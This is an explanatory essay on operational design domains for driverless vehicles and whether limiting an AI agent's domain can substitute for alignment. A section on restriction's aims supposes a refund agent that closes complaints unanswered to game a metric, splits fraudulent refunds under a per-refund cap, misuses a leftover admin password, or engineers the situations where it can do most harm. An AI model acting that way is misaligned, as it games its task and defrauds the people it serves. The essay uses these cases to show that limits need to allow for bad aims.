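# Operational design domains: can limiting where AI agents act stand in for stronger alignment?

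## What an operational design domain is, and the question it raises for AI agents

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which engineers design an automated system to run. The term comes from self-driving cars, where an ODD usually covers the area, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which a car may drive itself. Companies use these limits to keep a car out of situations it would handle badly.

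Suppose that on the rainy, foggy night of November 20, 2026, a woman in San Francisco orders a ride across the city from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Nobody will sit in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California's regulators, sets out the conditions for such a trip. Both addresses must lie inside a mapped area, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved in November 2025. The domain includes every type of road, from freeways to parking lots, and every speed limit. The cars may drive at any hour and in any rain or fog, but not when snow or ice widely covers the roadway. Waymo can also tighten these conditions, for instance at certain hours or near certain road features, and one such restriction applies to this trip. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported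 that same day that the company had paused freeway driving across the country after trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles, so the car has to keep to city streets.

The ride also depends on rules that are not part of the domain. To charge fares, a company needs the California Public Utilities Commission to approve its passenger safety plan, in addition to the DMV's permit, and Waymo's account holders in the state must be at least 18 (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, a letter from the commission). These rules govern the taxi business rather than the driving conditions that the domain covers. The domain the DMV approved is an outer limit. On November 20 it included freeways, but Waymo kept its cars off them.

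### The definition, and Levels 4 and 5

The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a standard for vehicle engineers usually called J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can concern the surroundings, the geography, the time of day, or the presence or absence of particular traffic and road features. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, still uses the same definition. Separate standards cover how to write out these conditions.

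All the conditions must hold at once. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle designed to drive only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. At dusk that vehicle is outside its domain, even though it is still on the base. The word "designed" means that a domain is the manufacturer's claim about what it built the system for. It is neither a measurement of where the system performs well nor a physical barrier, so a car can fail inside its domain and might drive well for a while outside it.

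J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5. Only the top two levels matter here. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its domain, and if something breaks or the domain ends, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop without relying on a person to take over. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) gives driverless ride-hailing inside a bounded area as an example. A Level 5 system would have no domain, or an unlimited one in the wording of the ISO specification *Road Vehicles*. SAE International's more careful definition requires a Level 5 system to cope with all the road conditions that a human driver could manage in that region of the world, so a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road can stop a Level 5 car too.

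A higher level of automation is not always harder to build. People movers and airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep other traffic out. A Level 3 car, which may still call on a person for help, is much harder to build if it has to share open roads with other drivers in bad weather. The shuttles are probably the oldest evidence that a simple enough environment can substitute for ability, since they ran without drivers long before anyone could build a car that coped with a busy street.

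### Novelty, distribution shift, the long tail, geofences and alignment

A situation is novel, in the sense that matters for safety, when it differs from those in a system's training and testing in a way that changes what the system ought to do. A parked car in a colour that the software has never met is new without being novel, since the right action is to drive around it as usual. A flooded road is a different matter. It can look much like a wet one, and a system that knows only wet roads will carry on when it ought to stop. Some of Waymo's cars did drive into floodwater, and the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles in early May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). (The newspaper put this down to a software defect, so it may not have been a case of novelty in the strict sense.)

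Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in use. No single situation has to be new. For example, a car might fail on one wet trip in 1,000 and one dry trip in 100,000. Tests in a desert city where 1% of trips are wet would find about 2 failures per 100,000 trips. In a city where 20% of trips are wet, the same car would fail about 21 times per 100,000 trips. That is about ten times the rate found in testing, even though the car drives just as well in each kind of weather as it did before.

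The long tail is made up of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Toll booths and police traffic stops are mild examples, and a mattress in the fast lane is a stranger one. Suppose there are a thousand such kinds, each occurring on one trip in a million. Waymo was providing about 500,000 trips a week in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. A fleet of that size would encounter each kind about once every two weeks, and situations from the tail as a whole about 500 times a week.

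A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's software will not plan a route across. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo's Northern California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San José before the DMV enlarged the area in November 2025, so the company could not offer a driverless ride across the bay to Oakland. Geofences work well for hazards that stay in one place, such as a difficult junction, but they don't help with snow that falls inside the boundary.

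Alignment is the degree to which an agent's aims and priorities match what the people it serves and affects would want. Suppose a company tells a software agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent closes them all without answering them. The agent may have lacked the skill to tell that the company wanted its customers helped. But if it could tell, and closed the complaints anyway because its priority was the number, the problem is its alignment, and making it more skilful would not fix that.

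### Keeping an agent out, or making it cope

When engineers expect a system to handle some situation badly, they can keep it out of that situation or change it so that it handles the situation well. Waymo did both in 2026. In May it took its cars off all US freeways but kept them running on ordinary streets while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times. The restriction took effect immediately, but it also meant that nobody could take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway over the holiday weekend (SFist, 2026).

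Changing the software took longer and was less certain to work. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported at the end of July that freeway trips were coming back, and traced the May pause to several robotaxis that had driven into sections closed for construction. By November Waymo had stopped freeway driving again, partly because of construction zones. The software change seems not to have fixed the problem, though the later failures may have differed from the earlier ones. Keeping the cars off freeways did not remove the underlying weakness either, because they still encountered construction zones on city streets, at lower speeds.

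Safety engineers treat restricting a system's operating conditions and improving the system itself as partly interchangeable. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a research programme at the University of York, Hawkins traces the limits of a domain to shortfalls in the vehicle. Cameras may work poorly against low, bright sun, for example, and water or ice may lengthen the stopping distance. If engineers cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the conditions they have set, Hawkins advises that they may have to set narrower ones. On this view, engineers could reduce the risk from glare either by fitting a better camera or by ruling out driving into low sun.

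A simple formula makes the exchange exact. Let $D$ be the domain, and let $f(s)$ be how often a situation $s$ comes up per trip or task. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that the system handles it badly, and $h(s)$ the harm that results when it does. The expected harm per task is

$$R = \sum_{s \in D} f(s)\,p(s)\,h(s).$$

Keeping the system out of a situation removes that situation's term from the sum, while making the system handle it better lowers $p(s)$. For a given value of $R$ that people are willing to accept, how much good handling can restriction replace, and does the answer change as the domain grows?

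The answer is easy at the extremes. The airport shuttle's domain contains so few situations that $p(s)$ can be terrible everywhere else without affecting $R$. The makers of a Level 5 car cannot exclude any situation that a human driver could manage. For the domains in between, the answer depends on what a larger domain adds. In December 2022, when Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides, its approved area took in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Three years later it took in the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. If most of those extra streets present the old situations in new places, expansion reduces safety only a little. If each new region brings its own long tail of rare situations, then $p(s)$ has to fall as the domain widens to keep $R$ constant, and restriction contributes less and less to safety. Waymo told the regulators that its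 technology had proved "highly transferable to new environments", but it was seeking a larger permit when it said so. It also told them that it completes a thorough validation before it sends driverless cars into any new area, which is what one would expect from engineers who thought that transfer might fail.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It might answer a shop's customers and issue refunds, or write and run code. Nobody yet knows how to give such an agent judgment that people can trust in every situation. Limiting the agent to a narrow domain might let people use it before anyone solves that problem, much as the shuttle came before the robotaxi.

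*Autonomous Systems on a Leash*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, argues for extending the ODD to any AI system. It argues that an open environment produces more unexpected situations, while a narrow one makes it easier to check that the system can handle everything relevant. Its examples of narrow environments are driverless subway trains and robots in safety cages. Its example of an open one is automated driving on public roads, which it says people still have to monitor. That example is out of date, because Waymo carries paying passengers on public roads with no driver on board. The trade-off between openness and automation seems real, but as systems improve, they can operate in more open environments without a person monitoring them.

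The analogy has a bigger gap. Limits on robotaxis make up for weaknesses of skill, such as failing to recognise a closed lane or judge the depth of water, but with AI agents people also worry about alignment. A restriction that makes up for a lack of skill may do nothing about bad priorities, depending on what the restriction is for.

### Three aims of restriction

People restrict automated systems to expose them to fewer unfamiliar situations, to limit the damage from each mistake, or to give an agent with bad aims fewer opportunities to act on them. People often treat these purposes as one when they argue about restriction, but a measure that serves one may do nothing for the others.

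Waymo's rule against driving on widespread snow and ice reduces unfamiliar situations. In the formula, it brings $f(s)$ to zero or close to it for situations where $p(s)$ is high. The shop could do something similar by passing its refund agent only messages about ordinary orders, written in languages its staff had used in tests.

The 25-mile-an-hour cap on the military base mainly makes collisions less harmful, which lowers $h(s)$. The vehicle still meets the same trucks and people at the same crossings as it would at 50. It also has more time to react, which lowers $p(s)$ somewhat. For the refund agent, the equivalent is a limit of, say, $50 on any one refund. The agent will misread as many messages as before, but each misreading will cost less.

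Restricting where a system operates in order to limit the opportunities of an agent with bad aims has hardly any precedent in driving. Engineers don't geofence a car out of concern that it wants to leave the area. The formula is also a poor guide here because it assumes that the world determines $f(s)$ independently of the system's weak points. An agent with bad aims could look for the situations in which it can do the most harm and bring them about. A term that was negligible in testing because $f(s)$ was tiny could then dominate the sum. The agent would be causing a distribution shift, and years of safe robotaxi trips provide very little evidence about that kind of shift.

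The refund agent shows that a limit that guards against honest error may not stop an agent with bad aims. A $50 ceiling on each refund is good protection against mistakes, but an agent that wanted to move money to an accomplice could issue a thousand $50 refunds, for a total of $50,000. The shop would need a limit on the daily total as well. Or suppose the shop passes the agent only routine orders but leaves it holding the administrator's password to the payment system. The agent will rarely face an unfamiliar situation, but if it has bad aims it doesn't need one, because it can use the password while handling a routine order.

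## How the limits of a domain are written down

Engineers describe a domain by listing the features of the world that could affect driving and stating what the vehicle may encounter for each one. Standards call these features attributes. Rainfall, for example, is an attribute that can take values such as "none" and "light".

Engineers can start from a published list of attributes instead of thinking of every one themselves. Khastgir (2020) set out such a list in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which BSI published as PAS 1883. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the list contributed to ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*), and BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the international standard.

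### Attributes, ranges and forbidden combinations

Both lists sort attributes under the same three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location never changes. Environmental conditions include weather, smoke and dust, light, and connectivity (radio links and satellite positioning). Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle's own speed.

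Suppose a port company wants a driverless truck to carry containers from the quay to a warehouse. Its engineers might choose ten attributes and divide each into four values, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for the truck. A real description would have many more.

| Attribute | Four values, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Road type | port yard; private link road; public main road; motorway |
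| Speed limit | up to 10 mph; 11–20; 21–40; above 40 |
| Junctions | none; T-junction; crossroads; roundabout |
| Road surface | dry; wet; standing water; snow or ice |
| Rain | none; light; moderate; heavy or worse |
| Wind | up to 8 metres per second; 8–14; 14–21; above 21 |
| Visibility | over 1 km; 500 m–1 km; 100–500 m; under 100 m |
| Light | day; dusk or dawn; night with street lights; night without |
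| Other road users | none; motor vehicles; cyclists too; pedestrians too |
| Connectivity | data link and positioning; positioning only; data link only; neither |

The engineers then decide which values to permit. These limits must be numbers, because the truck's software has to compare them with measurements. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50, with two further bands above that. He also requires anyone who sets a rain limit to state the period and area over which they measure the rain.

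The effect of a rainfall limit depends heavily on the period over which the rain is averaged. If rain falls at 48 millimetres an hour for ten minutes and at 2.4 for the remaining fifty, the average over the hour is 10. A truck with a limit of 10, averaged hourly, could drive for the whole hour without exceeding it, even though for ten minutes the rain was almost five times as heavy as the limit.

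Khastgir's worked example leaves out the period. It comes from an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park and permits wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres an hour. He writes the description both as a checklist and as sentences. The checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", while the sentences permit both without mentioning depth. This is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a limit can be lost when someone copies a description from one format into another.

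Some conditions are acceptable separately but not together. One of Khastgir's sample descriptions permits motorways except in rain. *Road Vehicles* describes a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A checklist with one row per attribute can't express such a rule, so engineers have to write it as a sentence or in code.

The rules can get complicated. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, gives the example of a vehicle that cannot use roads with pedestrians or cyclists at night unless the speed limit is below 30 mph or there is street lighting. Complicated rules can also cause errors in the software that selects tests. If a vehicle cannot turn right at roundabouts, a simple search might reject every test that contains both a right turn and a roundabout. That would include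 a test in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout, even though the vehicle should be able to do both.

Connected Places Catapult also argues that a domain should contain only conditions that the vehicle can predict before it commits to entering them. A domain cannot reasonably permit motorways but exclude being overtaken, since another driver might overtake at any moment. The port truck's domain can reasonably exclude cyclists if the company controls the gates, but not on a public road.

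### Tying each limit to the equipment

The reason for a limit should lie in the vehicle's sensors, brakes or software. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* shows how engineers can find such reasons by experiment. Osborne and Hawkins are developing a robot to carry small packages around an office building. They tested its sensors in a laboratory on a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container, both in darkness and under light of different brightness, colour and angle.

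No single sensor detected all three objects in every light. In the dark, the robot needed both lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a sensor that builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Osborne and Hawkins also flagged light levels of 11 lux or less, which is very dim for an office, as a condition to watch. If the infrared camera broke down while the lighting was out, the robot would be effectively blind.

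If a limit is written down with its reason, an engineer can work out what would have to change before anyone relaxed it. For example, a second infrared camera might be enough to allow operation at night. A bare rule of "daytime only" doesn't include the reason, so a later team might drop it without realising what it was for.

### What the number of combinations leaves out

ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, has worked on a computer language for describing domains, and ASAM (2025) released version 1.0 that April. In one of the notations that the association considered earlier, a domain is a rule that returns true or false for every possible combination of values. For the port truck, the number of combinations is

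$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

Removing the hardest value from every attribute leaves $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations, about 6% of the original number. Removing the two hardest leaves $2^{10}$, or 1,024, about 0.1%. The truck would then keep to the port yard and the private link road, at 20 mph or less, in no more than light rain. Forbidding a single pairing of conditions removes far fewer combinations. For example, a ban on motorways in any rain removes $3 \times 4^8$, or 196,608, about 19% of the full set.

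The drop from a million combinations to a thousand can overstate the gain in safety, because the count gives every combination equal weight. Suppose that for each attribute, one value holds on 97% of trips and the other three on 1% each, independently of the other attributes. Then every attribute has its usual value on $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%, of trips. Removing two of the rare values from every attribute eliminates 99.9% of the combinations but only 18% of the trips, since $0.98^{10}$ is about 0.82. Removing the usual value from just one attribute eliminates a quarter of the combinations and 97% of the trips.

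The count gives the number of terms in the sum for expected harm, but not their sizes. A company could remove a million combinations that almost never occur, or that the truck would have handled well anyway, and leave $R$ nearly unchanged. The engineers need driving data from the port to know how often a combination occurs.

The count also depends on how finely the engineers divide each condition. If they split "heavy or worse" rain in two, the total rises to $5 \times 4^9$, or 1,310,720, even though the weather at the port has not changed. The total also includes combinations that hardly ever exist, such as heavy rain on a dry road, or a motorway with a speed limit of 10 mph.

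Each of the 1,024 remaining combinations covers many situations. "Private link road, light rain, other vehicles present" includes both a van waiting to turn and a van pulling out a few metres in front of the truck. *Road Vehicles* therefore distinguishes a domain from a scenario, which adds how the other road users behave. The engineers could test the truck once in every permitted combination and still see very little of what can happen in the domain.

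### Permitted or forbidden by default

A description also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention, and Connected Places Catapult compares two. A restrictive description lists what the vehicle may encounter and forbids everything else, whereas a permissive one lists what is forbidden and allows the rest. ASAM points out that a blank description would permit every condition on the attribute list if it were permissive and none if it were restrictive.

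| Condition | Restrictive description | Permissive description |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the description | inside the domain | outside |
| Not listed, but on the standard attribute list | outside | inside |
| On neither list | outside | undefined |

The bottom row is the strongest argument for the restrictive rule. A vehicle can't have been specifically designed for a condition nobody thought of, so under the SAE definition that condition should count as outside the domain. A permissive description doesn't settle whether it is inside or outside, and the manufacturer and the regulator may assume different things.

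The permissive rule keeps descriptions short, but it can let conditions in by accident. In ASAM's example, an engineer who says nothing about lane width has claimed that the vehicle can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is too narrow for most cars. The restrictive rule makes descriptions longer and excludes many harmless things. If the port's engineers applied it literally, the truck would have to stop whenever it passed an object they hadn't listed, such as an inflatable snowman. In practice they would use broad categories, such as "stationary object", and accept that each category includes things they haven't thought of.

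Neither the permissive nor the restrictive rule is safe when the attribute list changes. Suppose a new edition adds a type of junction. A permissive description written earlier now allows that junction, although nobody designed the truck for it. A restrictive one forbids it, but engineers also use descriptions to choose tests, so they would leave the junction out of testing even if the truck could still meet one on its route. Connected Places Catapult concludes that choosing between the rules is unlikely to prevent such errors. It recommends tying each description to a single version of the list and building a tool that shows users any change of meaning when they switch versions.

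Connected Places Catapult also suggests adding an item called "other" at each level of the list. Engineers could then forbid unusual junctions without naming each one. This seems useful when a vehicle can tell that something fits none of the known types, though it might mistake an unusual junction for an ordinary one.

Even restrictive descriptions tend to be permissive in places. Under *Road Vehicles*, permitting a broad attribute also permits everything beneath it, so permitting "rain" includes a cloudburst, which in Khastgir's scheme means more than 100 millimetres an hour. Likewise, permitting a zone permits everything inside it that the description doesn't explicitly exclude. Geofences are therefore less precise than they look, because the roads inside them change over time. Connected Places Catapult wants the description to specify which changes to the roads are acceptable, so that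 the vehicle can treat any other change as a departure from its domain.

### The York proposal

Osborne and Hawkins argue that judging whether a system is safe requires more than a description of its surroundings. They want engineers to write three linked descriptions of where the system operates, what it must do by itself, and how it carries out its tasks there. The third consists of scenarios, which are sequences of actions and events. They call the three together the context of safe operation.

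Their example is a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the front lidar fails, an analyst judging the danger needs to know what the shuttle is doing, such as crossing a junction or approaching a pedestrian crossing, as well as the weather and road layout. Similarly, standing water might be a small problem for the port truck when it is crawling in a straight line along an empty quay, but a serious one if it has to brake for a van.

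Osborne and Hawkins reject the idea that the first description should catalogue everything that might appear, because most of the detail would have no effect on safety and there would be too much of it to manage. Describing people alone could mean recording their height, age, the colour of their clothes and whether they are wearing a hat. Osborne and Hawkins concede that a complete description of a complex, open environment "could be an intractable task".

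They propose to start with a rough description and add detail only when a safety analysis shows it is needed. For the office robot, the first version covered little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with the stairs and toilets out of bounds. The team looked for hazards, set safety requirements and chose sensors. Those choices showed which details mattered, so the team added the brightness, angle and colour temperature of the light, along with the three awkward objects. The process repeats with each further design decision.

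This seems a sensible way to spend limited effort, but the evidence for it is thin. Osborne and Hawkins tried it on one application, in a building whose layout and furniture they could inspect, and they built all the models by hand. The approach is also somewhat circular, because analysts decide where to add detail by examining a description that may already omit what matters.

Broad categories reduce this problem somewhat. The first version of the robot's domain required it only to detect objects and keep a safe distance from them, without knowing what they were. This requirement covers objects that nobody listed, as long as the sensors can detect them. The transparent container also counts as an object, but some of the sensors missed it in some kinds of light.

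### Attributes that nobody named

A description can explicitly exclude only the conditions its writers thought to name. A restrictive default, which also excludes any condition not listed, does not really solve this, because an automated truck's software checks only the attributes it measures and can miss a condition nobody foresaw.

Suppose people are welding beside the private link road, and the flashes dazzle the truck's cameras. None of the ten attributes covers welding. If flashes came in four strengths, describing them would require an eleventh attribute, making 4,194,304 combinations. Without it, each of the 1,024 permitted combinations would include four different cases, and the truck's software would classify all four as inside its domain. The truck might cope with three of them and hit something in the fourth. The company could argue afterwards that the welding put the truck outside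 its domain, which might matter in court, but the software's domain check would not have stopped the truck.

*Road Vehicles* states that in practice no description will cover everything in the place where a vehicle has to work. ASAM considers a description complete if it places every attribute on the underlying list inside or outside the boundary, though the list itself can never be exhaustive. An engineer's description could therefore pass a completeness check with the welding still missing.

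The lists of attributes are getting longer. In 2020 Khastgir mentioned temperature only in a note, as something engineers might consider, along with hail, freezing rain and solar flares. Three years later *Road Vehicles* gave air temperature its own clause. The newer guide adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, according to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*. These additions help, but they also show that earlier lists left out things that later authors thought worth including.

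Engineers can cover some causes they haven't named by setting limits on their effects. A minimum visibility of 500 metres covers fog, smoke, dust and anything else that might fill the air at a port. Osborne and Hawkins similarly argue that it may not matter whether water comes from rain or a spillage, as long as the engineers consider slippery floors and blurred lenses.

This method also has drawbacks. Khastgir warns that visibility is based on human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. Fog might affect a camera and a radar very differently. It is also harder to plan around an effect than a cause. The port can learn from a forecast that heavy rain is due in the afternoon, but the truck may not detect that its lens is blurred until it is already moving. And someone still has to think of the effect. A visibility limit would not cover the welding, because the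 air could be clear.

The usual reply is that engineers can revise the description as they learn. Hawkins advises them to review it throughout the system's life and to use operational experience to find where it needs more detail. For example, if a sensor turns out to be sensitive to a particular kind of light, they can describe that light more precisely. The reply is a strong one for a fleet, because after one truck has had trouble with welding, the company can keep all its trucks away from welders the next day. Waymo did something similar when it took all its cars off US freeways after several had driven into construction zones.

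But even if this reply is right, the description offers no protection during the first encounter. The outcome depends on the truck's general abilities, such as braking when its camera and lidar readings suddenly conflict, and on how much harm a mistake can do. A truck moving at 10 mph in a yard without pedestrians can go through many such encounters without serious harm, but at 65 mph on a freeway, the first one might kill somebody. So a company that relies on revising the description needs either a fairly capable vehicle or a domain in which mistakes do little harm.

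Revision also depends on someone noticing the failure and finding its cause. If the truck recorded only its ten attributes, several near misses beside the welders would look like unexplained errors in good daylight. The engineers would need the raw camera recordings, and probably a person to watch them, to add the missing attribute.

Even when a condition is written down, a vehicle still has to recognise it. Khastgir's list included flooded roadways in 2020, almost six years before Waymo recalled cars because some had driven into floodwater.

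## How much novelty remains inside the domain

A written domain cannot list every situation a car will meet, but engineers can count the kinds of situation the car has met exactly once and use that count to estimate how often it will meet a new kind. They can do this without knowing what the new kinds will be.

### Estimating how often something new turns up

This method is the Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a company sorts the unusual situations in its trip records into kinds, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Let $N$ be the number of trips so far, and $N_1$ the number of kinds that have appeared on exactly one trip. If no trip contains more than one unusual situation, the chance that the next trip brings a kind nobody has recorded is about

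$$P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

To see why, consider a kind of situation that comes up on a fraction $q$ of trips. The chance that it is absent from $N$ trips and then appears on the next is $q(1-q)^N$. The chance that it appears on exactly one of the first $N$ trips is $Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$. Dividing that by $N$ gives $q(1-q)^{N-1}$, which is almost equal to $q(1-q)^N$ when $q$ is small. This holds for every rare kind, so it also holds for their sum, without requiring an estimate of how many kinds exist.

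Suppose a company has recorded 1,000,000 trips, and 200 kinds of situation have come up exactly once. The chance of a new kind of situation on the next trip is 200 divided by 1,000,000, or one in 5,000. At 500,000 trips a week, roughly Waymo's volume in May 2026, cars would encounter a kind of situation new to the fleet on about 100 trips every week.

The estimate also works on the imaginary long tail described earlier, with a thousand kinds that each occur on one trip in a million. After a million trips, about 368 of those kinds would not have appeared, and about 368 would have appeared once. The true chance of something new on the next trip is therefore about 368 in a million, and the estimate gives the same figure. After ten million trips, which would take such a fleet 20 weeks, probably none of the thousand would remain unseen, so a long tail is manageable if it contains only a thousand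 kinds.

The estimate measures how often the car meets situations nobody has seen, not how dangerous they are. In the formula for expected harm, it is the sum of $f(s)$ over those situations and leaves out how badly the car would handle them and how much harm would follow. Many of the 100 weekly trips might involve something harmless, such as a parade float that the car can wait behind.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the records. If staff file a mattress and a sofa under separate headings, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. It will be too low if unusual situations go unnoticed, as when a car records a flooded road as a wet one. The estimate also relies on future trips coming from the same mix as past ones, so it does not apply to roads the fleet has never driven.

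### Restriction against a growing fleet

Suppose the company stops using the roads where half of its new situations arise. The chance of a new situation per trip falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001, and the weekly number falls from 100 to 50. If the fleet then doubles its trips to 1,000,000 a week, the weekly number returns to 100.

Each trip is still half as likely to bring a surprise, which is what matters to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi. But the weekly total of surprises matters to the city's fire department, which has to deal with every stuck car, and to a company that could lose its permit after one terrible crash. For them, restriction has only delayed the rise in that total as the fleet grows.

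A larger fleet also finds new situations faster, so its engineers can fix more of them. How much this helps depends on the long tail of rare situations. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once doubles whenever total trips quadruple. After 4,000,000 trips there would be 400 such kinds, and the chance of meeting a new kind would be 0.0001. At 500,000 trips a week, the extra 3,000,000 trips would take six weeks. Halving the chance again would take 24 weeks, and halving it once more would take 96. The restriction halved the chance in a day, without any car having to meet the situations first.

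### Koopman's argument about the heavy tail

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that fixing surprises one at a time may hardly reduce their overall rate. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles and fix what they find. The worlds differ only in how many kinds of surprise they contain. The bottom row of the table applies the Good–Turing reasoning to Koopman's numbers and is not from his talk.

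| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between appearances of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds found in a billion miles | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Kinds seen exactly once | about 0 | about 990 |

If there are many kinds of surprise, the engineers find and fix about a thousand problems and the car is only 1% better. The test results would at first look much the same as they would with few kinds, since the car meets about a thousand surprises in a billion miles either way. But when there are few kinds, each turns up about ten times, whereas when there are many, nearly every surprise is the only one of its kind. A company could therefore work out roughly which case it is in by checking its own records for repeats. If it finds almost none,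 it should not expect much from fixing each problem as it appears.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 blog post introducing his paper on the subject, Koopman concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach safety by a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He did not claim to have measured such a tail, and on his slide for the NASA talk he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

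An obvious objection is that a good fix covers more than the situation that prompted it. A car that learns to avoid a mattress has probably also learned to avoid a sofa. According to the same blog post, engineers can generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations, and this will help. How much it helps depends on the size of the classes. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into classes of ten, and fixing one member fixes the whole class. A billion miles of testing would then reveal about 10% of the classes, and the distance between surprises would rise to only 1.1 million miles. With classes of 70, the same testing would reveal half of them, and the distance would rise to double its starting value. The argument therefore depends largely on how far the car's learning generalises, which we can't determine from invented numbers.

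Koopman has since given reasons to expect small families. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that a situation may be new only because of how ordinary things combine. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a similar pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign around. A car that has seen thousands of people, poles and stop signs may still fail to distinguish these two situations.

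He also warns that training a car on a situation may not fix the problem. He speculates that this is related to end-to-end learning, where engineers train a system as a whole instead of programming its parts separately, because it can be hard to work out which new examples would remove an unwanted behavior. Waymo's second freeway pause of 2026 came months after the company had worked on its software for construction zones. This is consistent with his concern, but it doesn't show that end-to-end learning was the cause. Koopman thinks companies are easily a decade away from catching enough rare situations, if they can do it at all.

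Part of his argument is true by definition, because he counts every mistake not caused by an equipment fault as an edge case, meaning something too rare in the training data. So no mistake by a car with working equipment could be evidence against his view that rare cases are to blame. The claim about numbers is more useful because a company's records can be used to test it.

If the tail is as heavy as Koopman fears, restriction becomes more valuable. Engineers can fix only the problems somebody has found, but taking the cars off freeways removes every surprise that occurs only on freeways, including the 99% nobody has found yet. But restriction does little about surprises that could happen anywhere. For example, a company that wants to pick up passengers in a city can't exclude people who behave strangely near the kerb.

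### How much a clean record proves

A company with no serious failures can still not claim that its failure rate is zero. Suppose a car has a failure rate of $F$ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without failing is $(1-F)^n$, which is close to $e^{-Fn}$ when $F$ is small. If $F$ is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians reject such rates with 95% confidence. The highest rate that survives satisfies

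$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad F = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a car that has driven 3 million miles without a failure might still fail as often as once per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three gives

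$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo reported in a later safety update that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 275 million miles takes about 16 months. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, almost the RAND figure. That does not settle whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do, because 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for imperfect vehicles, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal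 crashes because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

The human figure is also disputed. The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since the number of people who die in a crash depends on much besides the driver. That correction is small, because the blog's national totals give about 1.09 deaths per fatal crash, which would raise 275 million miles to about 300 million. Using a national average matters more, because it includes rural highways and freeways, and a robotaxi that stays on city streets should be compared with people who drive there.

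Matching human drivers is the easiest thing to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would need about 11 billion miles to show that its cars have 20% fewer deaths, under the usual standards of 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That would take 53 years at 4 million miles a week. Much larger improvements, or improvements in outcomes more common than death, would show up sooner. Detecting 20% fewer reported injuries takes 161 million miles, which Waymo has already passed.

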